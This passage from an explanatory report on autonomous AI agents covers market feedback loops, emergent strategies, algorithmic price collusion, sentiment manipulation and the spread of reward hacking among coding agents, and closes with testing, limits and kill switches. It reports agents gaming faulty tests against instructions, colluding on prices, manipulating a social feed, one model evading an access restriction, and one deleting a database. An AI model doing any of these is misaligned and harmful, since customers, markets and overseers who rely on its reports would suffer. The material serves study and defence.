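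The difference comes from the game, because an agent in the Federal Reserve experiment could do well by trusting its own signal, but an agent in the fund has to guess what the others will do, and its own signal is a clue to the signals they received. Neither experiment shows that language models are safe or dangerous in general, so an owner should look to whichever more closely resembles the agent's job.

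### Forced selling

An agent may also sell because a rule requires it to. Many investors limit their risk by holding fewer shares when prices become more volatile. For example, an agent that aims for annual volatility of 10% halves its holdings when volatility reaches 20%. Other agents sell after losing a set amount. Each rule protects the investor who uses it, but the sales lower the price and add to volatility, which can trigger other investors' rules. In October 1987, investors had $60–90 billion in strategies that sold automatically as prices fell, and that month's crash is the standard example of this feedback loop.

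In the simplest version, the formula for a loop that settles applies, so a 2% fall becomes 4% if the gain is 0.5 and 10% if it is 0.8. The gain rises with the share of the market the agents hold, the proportion of them that use such a rule, how much each sells for a given fall, and how strongly sales move the price.

Kohli's simulation makes a gentler assumption, based on research into large orders, that selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far. Each further sale then lowers the price by less, and the spiral stops. The simulation follows clients' agents trading 20 shares. Half the agents reduce their holdings when volatility rises, and 30% of the agents halve their holdings after a loss of 15%. If agents held 1% of the market, their trading would push the share index down by at least 0.6% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The fall would be at least 1.4% if they held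 5% of the market, and at least 2.2% if they held 15%.

Much of this effect comes from the agents' speed. Older automated advisers with the same views, which reviewed each client once a month on different days, caused falls only about half to two-thirds as large. The danger would barely show in ordinary statistics. When agents held 15% of the market, the index's annual volatility rose only from 19.5% to 19.7%.

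Kohli also replayed past crises with agents holding 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of about 40%, by almost nine percentage points. In the much slower crisis of 2008, they raised the market's lowest point slightly because they sold early and bought back before the bottom. Forced selling does the most harm when prices fall faster than other investors can respond.

The simulation then compared possible remedies, with agents holding 5% of the market.

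| Change | Effect on the worst falls caused by agents |
|---|---|
| Divide clients equally among ten AI providers | No measurable change |
| Add a lot of random noise to each agent's views | 12% larger, at a cost to clients of about 2.3% a year |
| Spread each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| Limit agents' total trading on days when it is heavy | 35% smaller |
| Give agents different risk thresholds and settings | 52% smaller |
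| Combine the last three | 63% smaller |

Among the single remedies, varied settings worked best against rules based on volatility, because every agent sees the same volatility and slower selling doesn't change that. Slower selling worked best against rules based on losses, because it softened large, sudden sales. This ranking is less certain than the finding that the combination works, because a simpler calculation by Kohli had suggested the opposite order. The combination reduced the worst falls by at least 59% under each of 14 alternative assumptions.

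The finding that more AI providers do not help comes from a model in which an agent's opinions mostly lead it to sell one share and buy another, so they seldom lower the whole market. When Kohli gave all the agents a false, pessimistic view for five days, the index fell by about 1.2% however many providers there were. When only one provider's agents received this view, the index fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients and by 0.19% if it served 10%. Using several providers is therefore good protection against the failure of one of them, but not against a false view that all their models share. This fits the results of Ross and colleagues.

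Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. The simulation also leaves out bargain hunters who might buy during a forced sale and traders who might worsen it by selling ahead of it. The percentages are rough, but they support changing both the rules that make agents sell together and the models that form their opinions.

### Testing an agent as part of a crowd

These experiments' conclusions differ mainly because the agents had different things in common. An owner can work out which situation applies to her agent and test for it.

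| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does the agent read the same sources as many others? | Give it and several rival models the same false story, and count how many make the same trade |
| Does it gain by leaving before others? | Run many copies together, make a few leave early, and see whether the rest follow |
| Does a rule force it to sell? | Assume everyone with a similar rule sells first, and recalculate the loss |

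The last test needs only arithmetic. The grocer's bot holds 50 shares that cost $50 each and sells them if the price falls by $2, so she expects to lose at most $100. If other bots with the same rule sell first and she gets only $43 a share, she loses $350. If she can't afford that, she should hold fewer shares. A different threshold would also help a little, but she can't know which thresholds other people have chosen.

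A choice that is good for the market may be bad for a single owner. In Kohli's simulation, clients did not lose from slower selling, but all the agents slowed down together. An owner whose agent sells over five days while everyone else sells in an hour may get the worst price. Ross and colleagues describe a similar conflict over the choice of model, since each firm wants the most capable one even if more variety would make the market safer. Owners are therefore unlikely to solve this problem by themselves.

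### The Bank of England's warnings

Hall told Parliament that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets. Six months later, the Bank's April 2026 letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, warned that risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly, as firms planned to use more advanced AI.

Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, that agents could amplify volatility in stressed markets by responding in similar ways to the same prompts or triggers, especially if their goals have drifted. She said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She also thought it unrealistic to expect a human in the loop for everything agents do.

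Besides market-wide pauses and simulations such as Project Logos, Breeden raised the possibility of building public policy goals into agents' objectives. That would be hard to achieve voluntarily, because an agent that doesn't sell in a crash may lose its owner money.

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee returned to the subject in November. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the committee's concern that many agents reacting to similar information could speed up the movement of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. This could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended. For example, if a million agents like the grocer's moved their owners' savings whenever another bank paid more interest, they could drain a bank of its deposits in an afternoon.

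The committee thinks agents have so far had limited use in the most important financial functions. In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 46% of the firms that answered in full used agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% used agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. These are percentages of firms, so they don't show how much of any market those agents could move.

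Forced selling already affects markets without AI agents. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) describes a sharp fall in the shares of AI companies after the American midterm elections, which some hedge funds made worse by selling to reduce their borrowing. In South Korea, funds that use borrowed money to multiply daily returns also deepened falls in share prices. A fund that promises twice the daily return holds $200 of shares for every $100 its investors put in. If shares fall by 10%, it has $180 of shares and $80 of investors' money, so it must sell $20 of shares to restore the two-to-one ratio.

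The committee blamed hedge funds and leveraged funds, not AI agents, for amplifying those falls. Agents could have contributed slightly without anyone noticing because, as Kohli points out, there is not yet large-scale data on their combined trading.

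## Testing for behaviour nobody designed

An owner who knows that many bots share a selling rule can predict that they will sell together. Behaviour that no rule calls for is harder to predict, so she has to look for it. People call such behaviour emergent, a word they use for three different things.

An agent may find a strategy that its designers never considered. A group of agents may do something that no member does alone, just as motorway traffic can stop without an accident. A large AI model may also have an ability that smaller versions lacked, such as multiplying long numbers. An owner can check for new abilities by testing the model she plans to use. Unforeseen strategies and group behaviour are harder to test for because they depend on where the agent works and which other agents are there.

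Someone who watches one agent closely may well notice a strange strategy, but checking agents one by one can miss what they do together. Ren and colleagues describe lending simulations in which every agent passed its own fairness check, yet together the agents put one group at a disadvantage.

### Hide-and-seek

A well-known example of an unforeseen strategy comes from a simulated game. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), two teams of one to three players learned hide-and-seek by trial and error. At each step, the hiders scored 1 if they were all hidden and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers scored the opposite. Nobody scored during the first 40% of the game, when the seekers could not move and the hiders could prepare.

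The players could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The scoring did not reward players for touching a box or a ramp.

| Games played, roughly | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 25 million | Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock the boxes in place |
| 100 million | Seekers use a ramp to jump into the shelter |
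| 110 million | Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the play area |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

The researchers had expected the locked ramps to end the contest, so the box riding surprised them. Box riding worked because the program let players move themselves whether or not they were touching the ground, so a seeker who stood on a box and gripped it could move both. Some hiders also learned to carry boxes as shields and run out of the play area.

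The hiders' average score would have been a poor way to detect new behaviour, because it kept falling even after they learned a new defence, locking all the boxes. Baker and colleagues also tracked how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the players locked, but box riding increased box movement only slightly, so somebody had to watch the games to recognise it.

A tester could also have missed the box riding by stopping too soon. It appeared about 270 million games after the locked ramps, a gap of more than two-thirds of all the games played up to that point. Fewer strategies appeared when the researchers varied the rooms and objects less, so tests in a simulation with little variety may miss behaviour that a more varied one would reveal.

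These programs needed so many games partly because they started with no knowledge of the world. An agent built on a language model may find a loophole on its first attempt, as OpenAI's model did when it spent an hour getting around a restriction on outside access.

The grocer's simulation could have a similar flaw. Suppose the simulated wholesaler refunds returned crates at the current price instead of the price she paid. Her agent might learn to buy milk before a price rise and return it afterwards. If the real wholesaler doesn't give such refunds, the agent can't make this profit outside the simulation. If it does, the agent will make money this way until the wholesaler closes her account.

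### How pricing programs avoid competing

A group of agents can harm customers even when each agent's choices look sensible. Two shops that agree to keep bread expensive break the law in most countries. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) asked whether two pricing programs could keep prices high without any agreement.

Their programs used Q-learning, like the trial-and-error investors in the fund experiment. In every period, both programs chose one of 15 prices at the same time. They could see only the prices from the period before. They could not send messages, had no instruction to cooperate and knew nothing about the market. After each choice, a program updated its estimate of what that price was worth, given the previous pair of prices:

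new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next period)

Here α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ sets how much weight the program gives future profit. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95.

Suppose a shop earns 5 a period while both shops charge a high price. If that lasts forever, it is worth 5 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or 100. Suppose the program's estimate for undercutting its rival is also 100. It tries a cut and earns 7, but the low price changes what the rival does next, and the best estimate from there is only 96. The new estimate for undercutting is:

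0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (7 + 0.95 × 96) = 99.73

Undercutting now looks slightly worse than keeping the price high, although it earned more that day.

The rival has to learn to respond to the cut, and both programs have to learn to return to the high price. Roughly, this happens in four steps:

1. Both programs start by choosing prices at random and recording what follows.
2. Each finds that after a rival's cut, lowering its own price earns more than losing customers.
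3. Each finds that its own cuts bring on a price war, so its estimate for cutting falls.
4. Each finds that when prices are low, raising them gradually pays, because the other program's price rises too.

The programs choose prices at random less often as they learn. In the main experiment, the chance of a random choice fell to about 2% after a million periods. Until then, random price cuts kept interrupting any high price, so only strategies that recovered from a cut could last.

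Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0% is what ordinary competition would give and 100% is what a monopoly would earn. The programs reached 85% on average, and between 70% and 90% over a wide range of settings. The figure was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

The researchers tested whether the programs punish price cuts, since high profits alone don't prove that they do. After the programs had settled, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single period and let the other respond. Each unit cost 1 to make, and ordinary competition would have set the price at about 1.47. When both programs had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price to about 1.54 in the next period, whatever the size of the first cut. Prices usually returned to their earlier level within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and cost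 the program that made it about 3–4% of its long-run profit.

Programs with no memory of past prices can't punish a rival for an earlier price cut, and they earned only slightly more than they would have under competition. The same was true of programs that gave little weight to future profits. Punishment therefore explains most of the high prices in this market.

### High prices through poor learning

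Programs can also keep prices high because they learn poorly. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak in which programs without memory restricted output, and so raised prices, even more than programs with memory.

Luck can produce this result, as it did for the trial-and-error investors who left a sound fund after one bad loss. Unlucky rounds can make a program underestimate what it earns by competing hard, so that it permanently stops doing so. If lucky rounds make the estimate too high, the program keeps competing and its later results soon correct the error. When two programs both hold back, each may earn more than if both had competed.

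Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found both routes in a simulated financial market. Their traders had private information about an asset's value. If they all traded heavily on it, the price would quickly reflect it and their profits would disappear, so each gained if all of them traded lightly.

Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank forum, explains that trading programs come to hold back in different ways depending on how much random trading there is. When there is little, an unusual price movement is a sign that somebody has traded too heavily, and the other programs can respond by trading heavily too. When there is a lot, the programs can't tell from the price who did what, but they still hold back because they have wrongly given up on heavier trading. He calls the first case "artificial intelligence" and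 the second "artificial stupidity".

Forcing one agent to compete for a while can show which explanation applies. If its rivals respond and its extra profit disappears, they are punishing it. If they carry on as before and it earns more, poor learning is the more likely cause. Better learning programs could fix the second problem but might make punishment more effective.

### Language models that set prices

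Language models don't need a million rounds of practice to raise prices above the competitive level. In experiments that Ren and colleagues summarise, GPT-4 agents did so quickly, and small changes in the wording of their instructions moved prices up or down. Agents that chose quantities instead of prices divided the markets among themselves. In another experiment, researchers used software to search for the most profitable prompts. The resulting agents kept prices near the monopoly level, including in new markets.

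In a simulated auction, sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. They colluded less when they faced possible regulatory oversight, and more when an authority figure pressured them. A boss's instruction to "hit the margin target" could therefore encourage more collusion than expected, though the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real firm.

Reading what agents write is an unreliable way to check their behaviour. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, which Ren and colleagues also cover, the most collusive model openly said it meant to cooperate, although its written reasoning was a poor guide to its choices. The model whose reasoning was the best guide to its choices also kept prices above the competitive level. A reviewer searching the logs for signs of conspiracy might find none, so an owner should also measure the prices.

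### Do such results need long training and similar rivals?

Calvano and colleagues' own paper contains much of the sceptics' case. At typical settings, the pricing programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take about 97 years in a shop that changed its prices every hour. The programs were also all of the same kind, which may have made it easier for them to coordinate.

When the researchers separated programs that had learned together and paired each with one it had not learned with, the measure of extra profit dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then rose in less than a tenth of the original training time, though not quite to its former level. Even a tenth of the original 97 years is too long to be a practical concern for a grocer.

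The programs can do most of their learning in a simulation, however, where a whole session takes a few seconds of computing. Prices also start to rise long before the programs settle. In financial markets, millions of trades can happen in hours or days. Calvano and colleagues caution that their results don't transfer directly to those markets, but Dou and colleagues have since found similar behaviour in a simulated financial market.

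The objection that the rivals were too similar is more serious. Giving one firm a quarter of the other's costs lowered the measure only to 71%, but both firms still used the same kind of program. Letting a competitor enter and leave at random lowered it below 60% and often made price cuts profitable. Different programs might disrupt cooperation further, and nobody should rule that out without testing it. But real firms' agents may be less varied than their owners think, because many use the same few language models.

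Simple trial-and-error programs need long training before they collude, which is a good reason to doubt that they will do so in a slow retail market. This doesn't rule out the risk from language models, which reached high prices quickly. How often agents collude in practice is unknown, and Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market.

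### Agents that exploit other traders

Agents can also profit by misleading somebody else's agent. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports research on AI speculators that exploit trend followers, investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes the scheme. A few large speculators with private information buy heavily at the same time and push up the price. Trend followers then buy, which pushes it up further, and the speculators sell to them. The scheme can also work in reverse with a falling price.

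Suppose two speculators each buy 1,000 shares at an average of $52 while the price rises from $50 to $55. Trend followers then push the price to $60. If the speculators sell together at an average of $56, each makes $4,000. But one who sells early might get $59 and make $7,000, leaving the other to sell at $53 and make $1,000. Each is tempted to sell early once the bubble is large. A speculator who sells early before a bubble has formed is hard to punish, because there is little profit to take away.

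These obstacles make the scheme harder than ordinary collusion. In Dou's simulations, AI speculators with a planning component overcame both. They learned to coordinate by reacting to price movements, without communicating, and made the market much more fragile when trend following was common. Hall feared roughly this from his imaginary agent Flo, but here several agents do it together.

The result depends on the market the researchers built, which has few speculators and in which the investors who might correct the price have limited money. Goldstein adds that in early theoretical work, human traders have an advantage over AI in many cases. But the grocer should take the idea seriously, because her bot follows trends, buying when the 10-day average price is above the 50-day average, and speculators might exploit that. She could add a program to her simulation that buys until her bot joins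 in and then sells, and see how much the bot loses.

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025), a simulated trader raised its profit by manipulating prices through posts on a social feed. The trader had two outputs. One set how many shares to buy or sell. The other was a number from −1 to 1, which software turned into an instruction such as "extremely negative" for a language model that wrote the posts. The trader received a reward when its portfolio gained value, and it was given no description of what either output did. A second trader read a sample of the posts, judged whether their tone was mostly positive or negative, and traded accordingly.

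Byrd ran 180 trials without the trader's posts and 180 with them, using real orders from nine stocks and funds. The average profit rose about 50%, from about $533 to $803. The average rose for seven of the nine, and the median rose for eight.

The size of the increase is uncertain because results varied widely between trials. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the gain at only about 1.4 times its standard error, and researchers usually want at least two. The second trader lost only about $2.50 more per trial, so most of the extra profit must have come from trading against the replayed orders, whose owners couldn't react. Byrd also measured profits over the same hour of data the trader had trained on, and the second trader never learned to rely less on the feed.

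The experiment is still a useful warning about what an owner connects to an agent. Talking up a share to sell it at a higher price is securities fraud in the United States, and a trading agent can't learn to do it if it has no way to post anything.

### How cheating spreads through a team

Agents can affect each other's behaviour even when they aren't rivals. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied teams of programming agents that could see each other's work. He ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. He recorded the design and main measure of each experiment before it began.

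Every agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade the agent to write code specially for the tests and told it to report a task it couldn't complete. The agent could honestly fail the test or report it, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

In the teams, agents could open a file that showed their teammates' code from the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

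In the first round, 33% of the agents cheated, even though the file was still empty and gave them no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions that said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that sentence. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when the sentence was missing and the file was empty. An owner could easily write such a sentence without suspecting that it would lead agents to cheat.

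Catching the cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer approved just one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. The record contained a method that passed the test, though it also showed that the method was unacceptable.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated because Vaid had instructed it to, and no work carried a label. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

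The comparison of 44% with 2% is weaker evidence than the team experiments. The neighbours who cheated after the first one were not chosen at random, so some parts of a network may have had more cheating for other reasons. In the team experiments, Vaid changed one feature of the record at a time, which makes the cause much clearer.

Cheating did not always carry over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% versus 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

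Behaviour also varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats more often than a GPT model, so this isn't a reliable ranking of companies. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. An owner therefore can't use the results to predict how often her own agents would cheat, but the results are strong evidence that testing each agent alone is not enough.

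Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests the agents can't see. Warnings should also come early. After one warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no label, but 82% did when it already labelled the cheat as accepted.

### A test plan for groups of agents

Suppose the grocer wants an agent to set her bread prices, and two nearby shops each already use one. She can test the three agents together in a simulation before she lets hers run unsupervised.

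She should choose her measures before running the simulation. For example, she might compare the average price of a loaf with the price that simple programs without memory reach in the same simulation. If she instead checked 20 unrelated measures afterwards and worried about any result that had a one-in-20 chance of arising by luck, she would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Measures chosen in advance won't capture a strategy that nobody imagined, so somebody should also read a random sample of the runs, as the hide-and-seek researchers had to watch the games, and test anything odd in new runs.

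**She should test her agent with different mixes of other agents.** If it has two rivals, and each can be a copy of her agent, one of two other language models or a simple fixed-rule program, there are ten possible pairs, and she can try them all. She should also combine agents that learned alongside each other with agents that are new to them. Some rivals should be trial-and-error programs, which acted differently from language models in Anand and colleagues' simulated fund. For agents that trade, group size also matters, because a few hundred can cause a crash that a few can't.

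**Tests should be long and repeated many times.** Each run should last at least as long as the agent will work between human reviews, and should continue after its behaviour seems to have settled. Repeating the runs lets testers estimate how rare a problem is. If 300 independent runs show no trouble, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such runs would go wrong.

**Replacing one agent at a time.** Suppose three shops' agents all charge about $3.60, and simple programs would charge $3.00. The tester should replace one agent with a program that always charges that agent's usual price and never reacts, then give the other two time to adjust. Removing the shop instead would leave less competition, which could raise prices by itself.

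| Agent replaced | Price at the other two shops afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | $3.60 |
| Hers | $3.15 |
| The first rival's | $3.20 |
| The second rival's | $3.55 |

In this invented result, prices stay high because the other shops' agents expect her agent and the first rival's to react to a price cut. The second rival's agent makes little difference. If no single replacement changes the price, any two of the agents may be enough to keep it high, so she should also replace them in pairs. In a team of agents that share their work, she should remove an agent's entries along with the agent, or the others can still copy them.

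A tester can trigger events that might take months to occur in an ordinary run. With agents that set prices, she can force one to cut its price and see whether the others punish it. In a team of agents, she can add an example of an accepted cheat to the shared record and count how many agents copy it.

### What a clean result leaves open

A simulation can reveal only behaviour it makes possible. If Byrd had left out the social feed, his trader would have had no way to manipulate anyone and would have looked harmless. The grocer's bread test has the same weakness if the real agents can read each other's websites or email the same suppliers and the simulated ones can't.

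The 1% figure also applies only to the conditions she simulated. A rival may change its model the day after her test, and an agent that keeps learning from real customers is no longer quite the one she tested. Some models may also detect that they are in a simulation and behave better there. She can reduce these gaps by repeating the test after every change she knows about, but her rivals have no reason to tell her when they change their models.

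She can't settle the matter from her own records after the agent starts work either. They show that bread is selling at $3.60, but not whether the other shops' agents would punish a cut or whether flour has become more expensive for everyone. She could try a cut for a few days and watch the response. Somebody would need access to all the programs to examine them. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities and courts could demand firms' pricing programs and test them in a simulated copy of the industry, which they could never do with human managers.

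## Setting limits, watching the agent and stopping it

Testing never finds every failure, so an owner also needs protections that work when an agent does something unexpected. It makes sense to start with those that prevent damage, such as narrow permissions and spending caps, because a stop button helps only after something has gone wrong.

### Permissions and hard limits

An agent can't misuse access it doesn't have. The grocer's bot needs to read prices and trade one company's shares, so its access key should not let it borrow, withdraw money or trade anything else. For agents that run computer systems, Bilal and colleagues separate tools that read from tools that make changes, and separate drafting a change from applying it. An agent can then write a new configuration without being able to install it.

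Hard limits restrict what the agent does with the access it has. For the bot's $10,000 account, they might look like this:

| Limit | Setting | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Order size | $3,000 | One order with an extra zero |
| Price | Within 2% of the last trade | Buying at an absurd price |
| Orders per minute | 2 | A loop that keeps sending orders |
| Total traded in a day | $6,000 | Many small orders that add up |
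| Shares held | $3,000 | A sudden fall before the bot can sell |
| Loss in a day | $300 | A strategy that has stopped working |

Each limit leaves a gap that another has to cover. Without the limit on the daily total, the limits on order size and rate would still let the bot buy and sell repeatedly until it had traded $2.34 million of shares in a 390-minute trading day. At a cost of 0.1% of each trade, that would take $2,340 from the account.

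Firms often split a large order into many small ones, and a fault can make the system keep sending small orders after the large one is complete, as happened at Knight Capital. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, therefore expects firms to check the original order, each small order and the running total (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026).

A loss limit can stop further trading, but it can't recover what a sudden fall has already cost. The owner has to control that risk through the size of the holding:

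largest holding = largest acceptable loss ÷ largest plausible sudden fall

If the grocer can accept a loss of $300 and thinks the price could drop 10% overnight, her bot should hold no more than $3,000 of shares.

A limit that is too tight will stop a bot that is working properly. If the account's daily results typically vary by 1% and follow a bell curve, such a bot will lose more than 2% on about six trading days a year, but more than 3% only about once every three years. Real results have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so even a 3% limit will produce some false alarms. ESMA also recommends warnings at lower thresholds, which give staff a chance to check the bot before it reaches a hard limit.

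The grocer can make some actions easier to reverse. Her software could hold each customer email for ten minutes before sending it, or move deleted files to a folder that the agent can't empty. She should test restoring a file from that folder, because an untested backup may not work.

### Why limits belong outside the agent

A limit enforced by the agent itself can fail when the agent does. If a trading bot fails to record 30 shares it has bought, it will calculate that it is 30 shares further from its limit than it is. A separate program that counts orders from the broker's records avoids this error. That program should also refuse orders when it can't reach the records, because the agent shouldn't add to a position of unknown size.

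ESMA advises firms to code hard limits into the trading algorithm where possible, so that no excessive order can enter the market. This works for an algorithm that follows fixed rules, but it protects much less against an agent that can edit its own program. Limits on such an agent need to run under a login it can't use.

Financial regulators already apply this principle to people. Under ESMA's guidance, a block doesn't count as hard if a trader can override it at the desk, and traders must not be able to get around a hard block by splitting a large order. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires American brokers, with limited exceptions, to keep their risk controls under their direct and exclusive control. A customer therefore can't raise the broker's limit. An owner has the same reason to keep the settings out of reach of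 an agent that tries too hard to finish its task.

### How fast a stop has to work

When an agent is losing money steadily, the total loss depends on how long it keeps running:

loss = loss per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to halt)

Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, or roughly $10 million a minute. At a constant rate, a halt after one minute would have prevented about 98% of the losses. The rate probably varied, and it may well have risen because the failed repair spread the fault to seven more servers. In that case, an early halt would have prevented an even larger share.

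Knight's staff noticed the growing position when the market opened. Nearly all the delay came from deciding what to do, and better monitoring alone would not have fixed that. The table shows how much the decision can affect losses when an agent loses $1,000 a minute.

| Arrangement | Detect | Decide | Halt | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner reads a summary that evening | 6 hours | 10 minutes | 1 minute | $371,000 |
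| An alert reaches staff, who look for the cause first | 5 seconds | 20 minutes | 1 minute | $21,100 |
| An alert reaches staff, who have orders to halt first | 5 seconds | 1 minute | 1 minute | $2,100 |
| Software halts the agent | 5 seconds | None | 1 second | $100 |

To find how much time is available for all three steps, divide the loss the firm can afford by the amount the agent could lose per minute. A firm that can afford to lose $50,000, and whose agent could lose $10,000 a minute, has five minutes. An agent that retries an expired password at 30 cents a minute wastes only $18 an hour, so an hourly check is enough.

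The formula doesn't apply when a single action does all the damage. When a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, for example, only narrower permissions would have helped.

Halting the agent before investigating an alarm is usually right, even if most alarms are false. Suppose an unnecessary halt costs a firm $5,000 in missed trades, while leaving a faulty agent running during the investigation would cost $500,000. Halting is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a real fault is above 5,000 ÷ 505,000, or about 1%.

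### Watching the agent

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm in the EU to monitor this trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event. At Knight's average rate, five seconds meant about 7,400 trades and a loss of about $850,000. This monitoring can end a run of bad trades, but it can't prevent the individual trades. Each order is still fully autonomous in the sense used here, although people are watching the stream.

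The trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it, and so must a risk team that doesn't report to that trader. ESMA explains that the head of a trading desk isn't independent enough to fill the risk team's role, and that an IT department generally lacks the power to challenge a trader. A small shop can't hire a risk team, but the grocer could ask her accountant to receive the same alerts.

Frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so an owner should rely mainly on records that the agent doesn't write. For a trading bot, these are the broker's lists of orders, holdings and cash. RTS 6 requires firms to compare their own trading logs with such outside records, and to do so in real time if the other party supplies them that way. A mismatch is a good reason to halt, because the agent is then basing its decisions on wrong information about its account.

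### Automatic pauses and the kill switch

Under RTS 6, a firm must also count how many times an algorithm has applied its strategy. After a set number, the system switches off until a designated member of staff switches it back on. Requiring a person to do this is important because an agent with a faulty rule will resume with the same rule if the pause ends by itself.

The regulation also requires a kill switch that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must be able to trace each order to the algorithm that sent it, so that it can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest alone. ESMA said in a published answer about the switch that a single decision should be enough to withdraw everything.

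For an AI agent, the steps should go in this order:

1. Revoke the agent's access key at the broker or other outside service.
2. Stop the agent's program, any copies or helper agents it has started, and any jobs it has scheduled.
3. Cancel the orders that are still waiting.
4. Check with the outside service that nothing is still running or waiting.
5. Decide what to do about completed actions, such as shares already bought.

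If the operator cancels the orders before revoking the key, the agent could send new ones in between. None of these steps should depend on a reply from the language model, which may take minutes or never come. The switch also has to work from wherever the responsible person is likely to be, including from a phone. The Meta director whose inbox was disappearing learned this too late. A practice halt every few months would reveal such a problem and take little effort.

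### When stopping does harm

A kill switch cancels orders but leaves the owner holding whatever the agent has already bought. If a bot buys one share and is halted before it sells a similar one to balance the risk, the account is more exposed than before. Selling everything at once may be no better, since a large, hurried sale lowers the price. RTS 6 requires firms to plan for this and to test their plans every year. They must have another way to manage open orders and positions, and must be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorder in the market.

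Other agents need a fallback too. If the grocer stops her ordering agent on a Friday night, the shop will have no milk on Saturday unless somebody else orders it. Her software could repeat the order from the same day last week, which may not be ideal but will rarely be far wrong. Anyone who halts a database repair needs to be able to restore the last complete version, because a half-finished repair may be worse than the original fault.

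When many firms stop trading, each for a sensible reason, they can together make a market worse, as they did in the flash crash of 2010. A firm that normally offers to buy and sell all day can reduce this harm by making smaller offers before it withdraws completely, but if its own system is faulty, it should stop immediately.

Stock exchanges also pause trading across the whole market when prices fall too far. In the United States, the thresholds are based on how far the S&P 500 share index has fallen since the previous day's close, according to the investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*.

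| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% | The market closes for the day | The market closes for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. The exchanges first adopted such halts in 1988, after the October 1987 crash. According to the SEC's history of the rule, the original thresholds were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index. A 250-point fall was about 12% of the index in 1988. By October 1997 the lower threshold was 350 points, which was less than 5% of the index. An owner's fixed dollar limits can go out of date in the same way if the account grows.

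A public threshold can also cause a rush to sell. If an index is down 6% and traders expect a halt at 7%, anyone who needs to sell has a reason to do so immediately, and those sales bring the halt closer. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt at 5% and a closure at 7%. On the rule's fourth day, the market closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. Prices were already falling because of worries about the currency and the economy, so the rule was not solely to blame. But the thresholds were so close that traders returning after the first halt had good reason to expect the closure.

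These market-wide halts do little to protect an owner from her own agent. Knight nearly ruined itself without moving the index close to a threshold that would trigger a halt.

### Who answers for what the agent does

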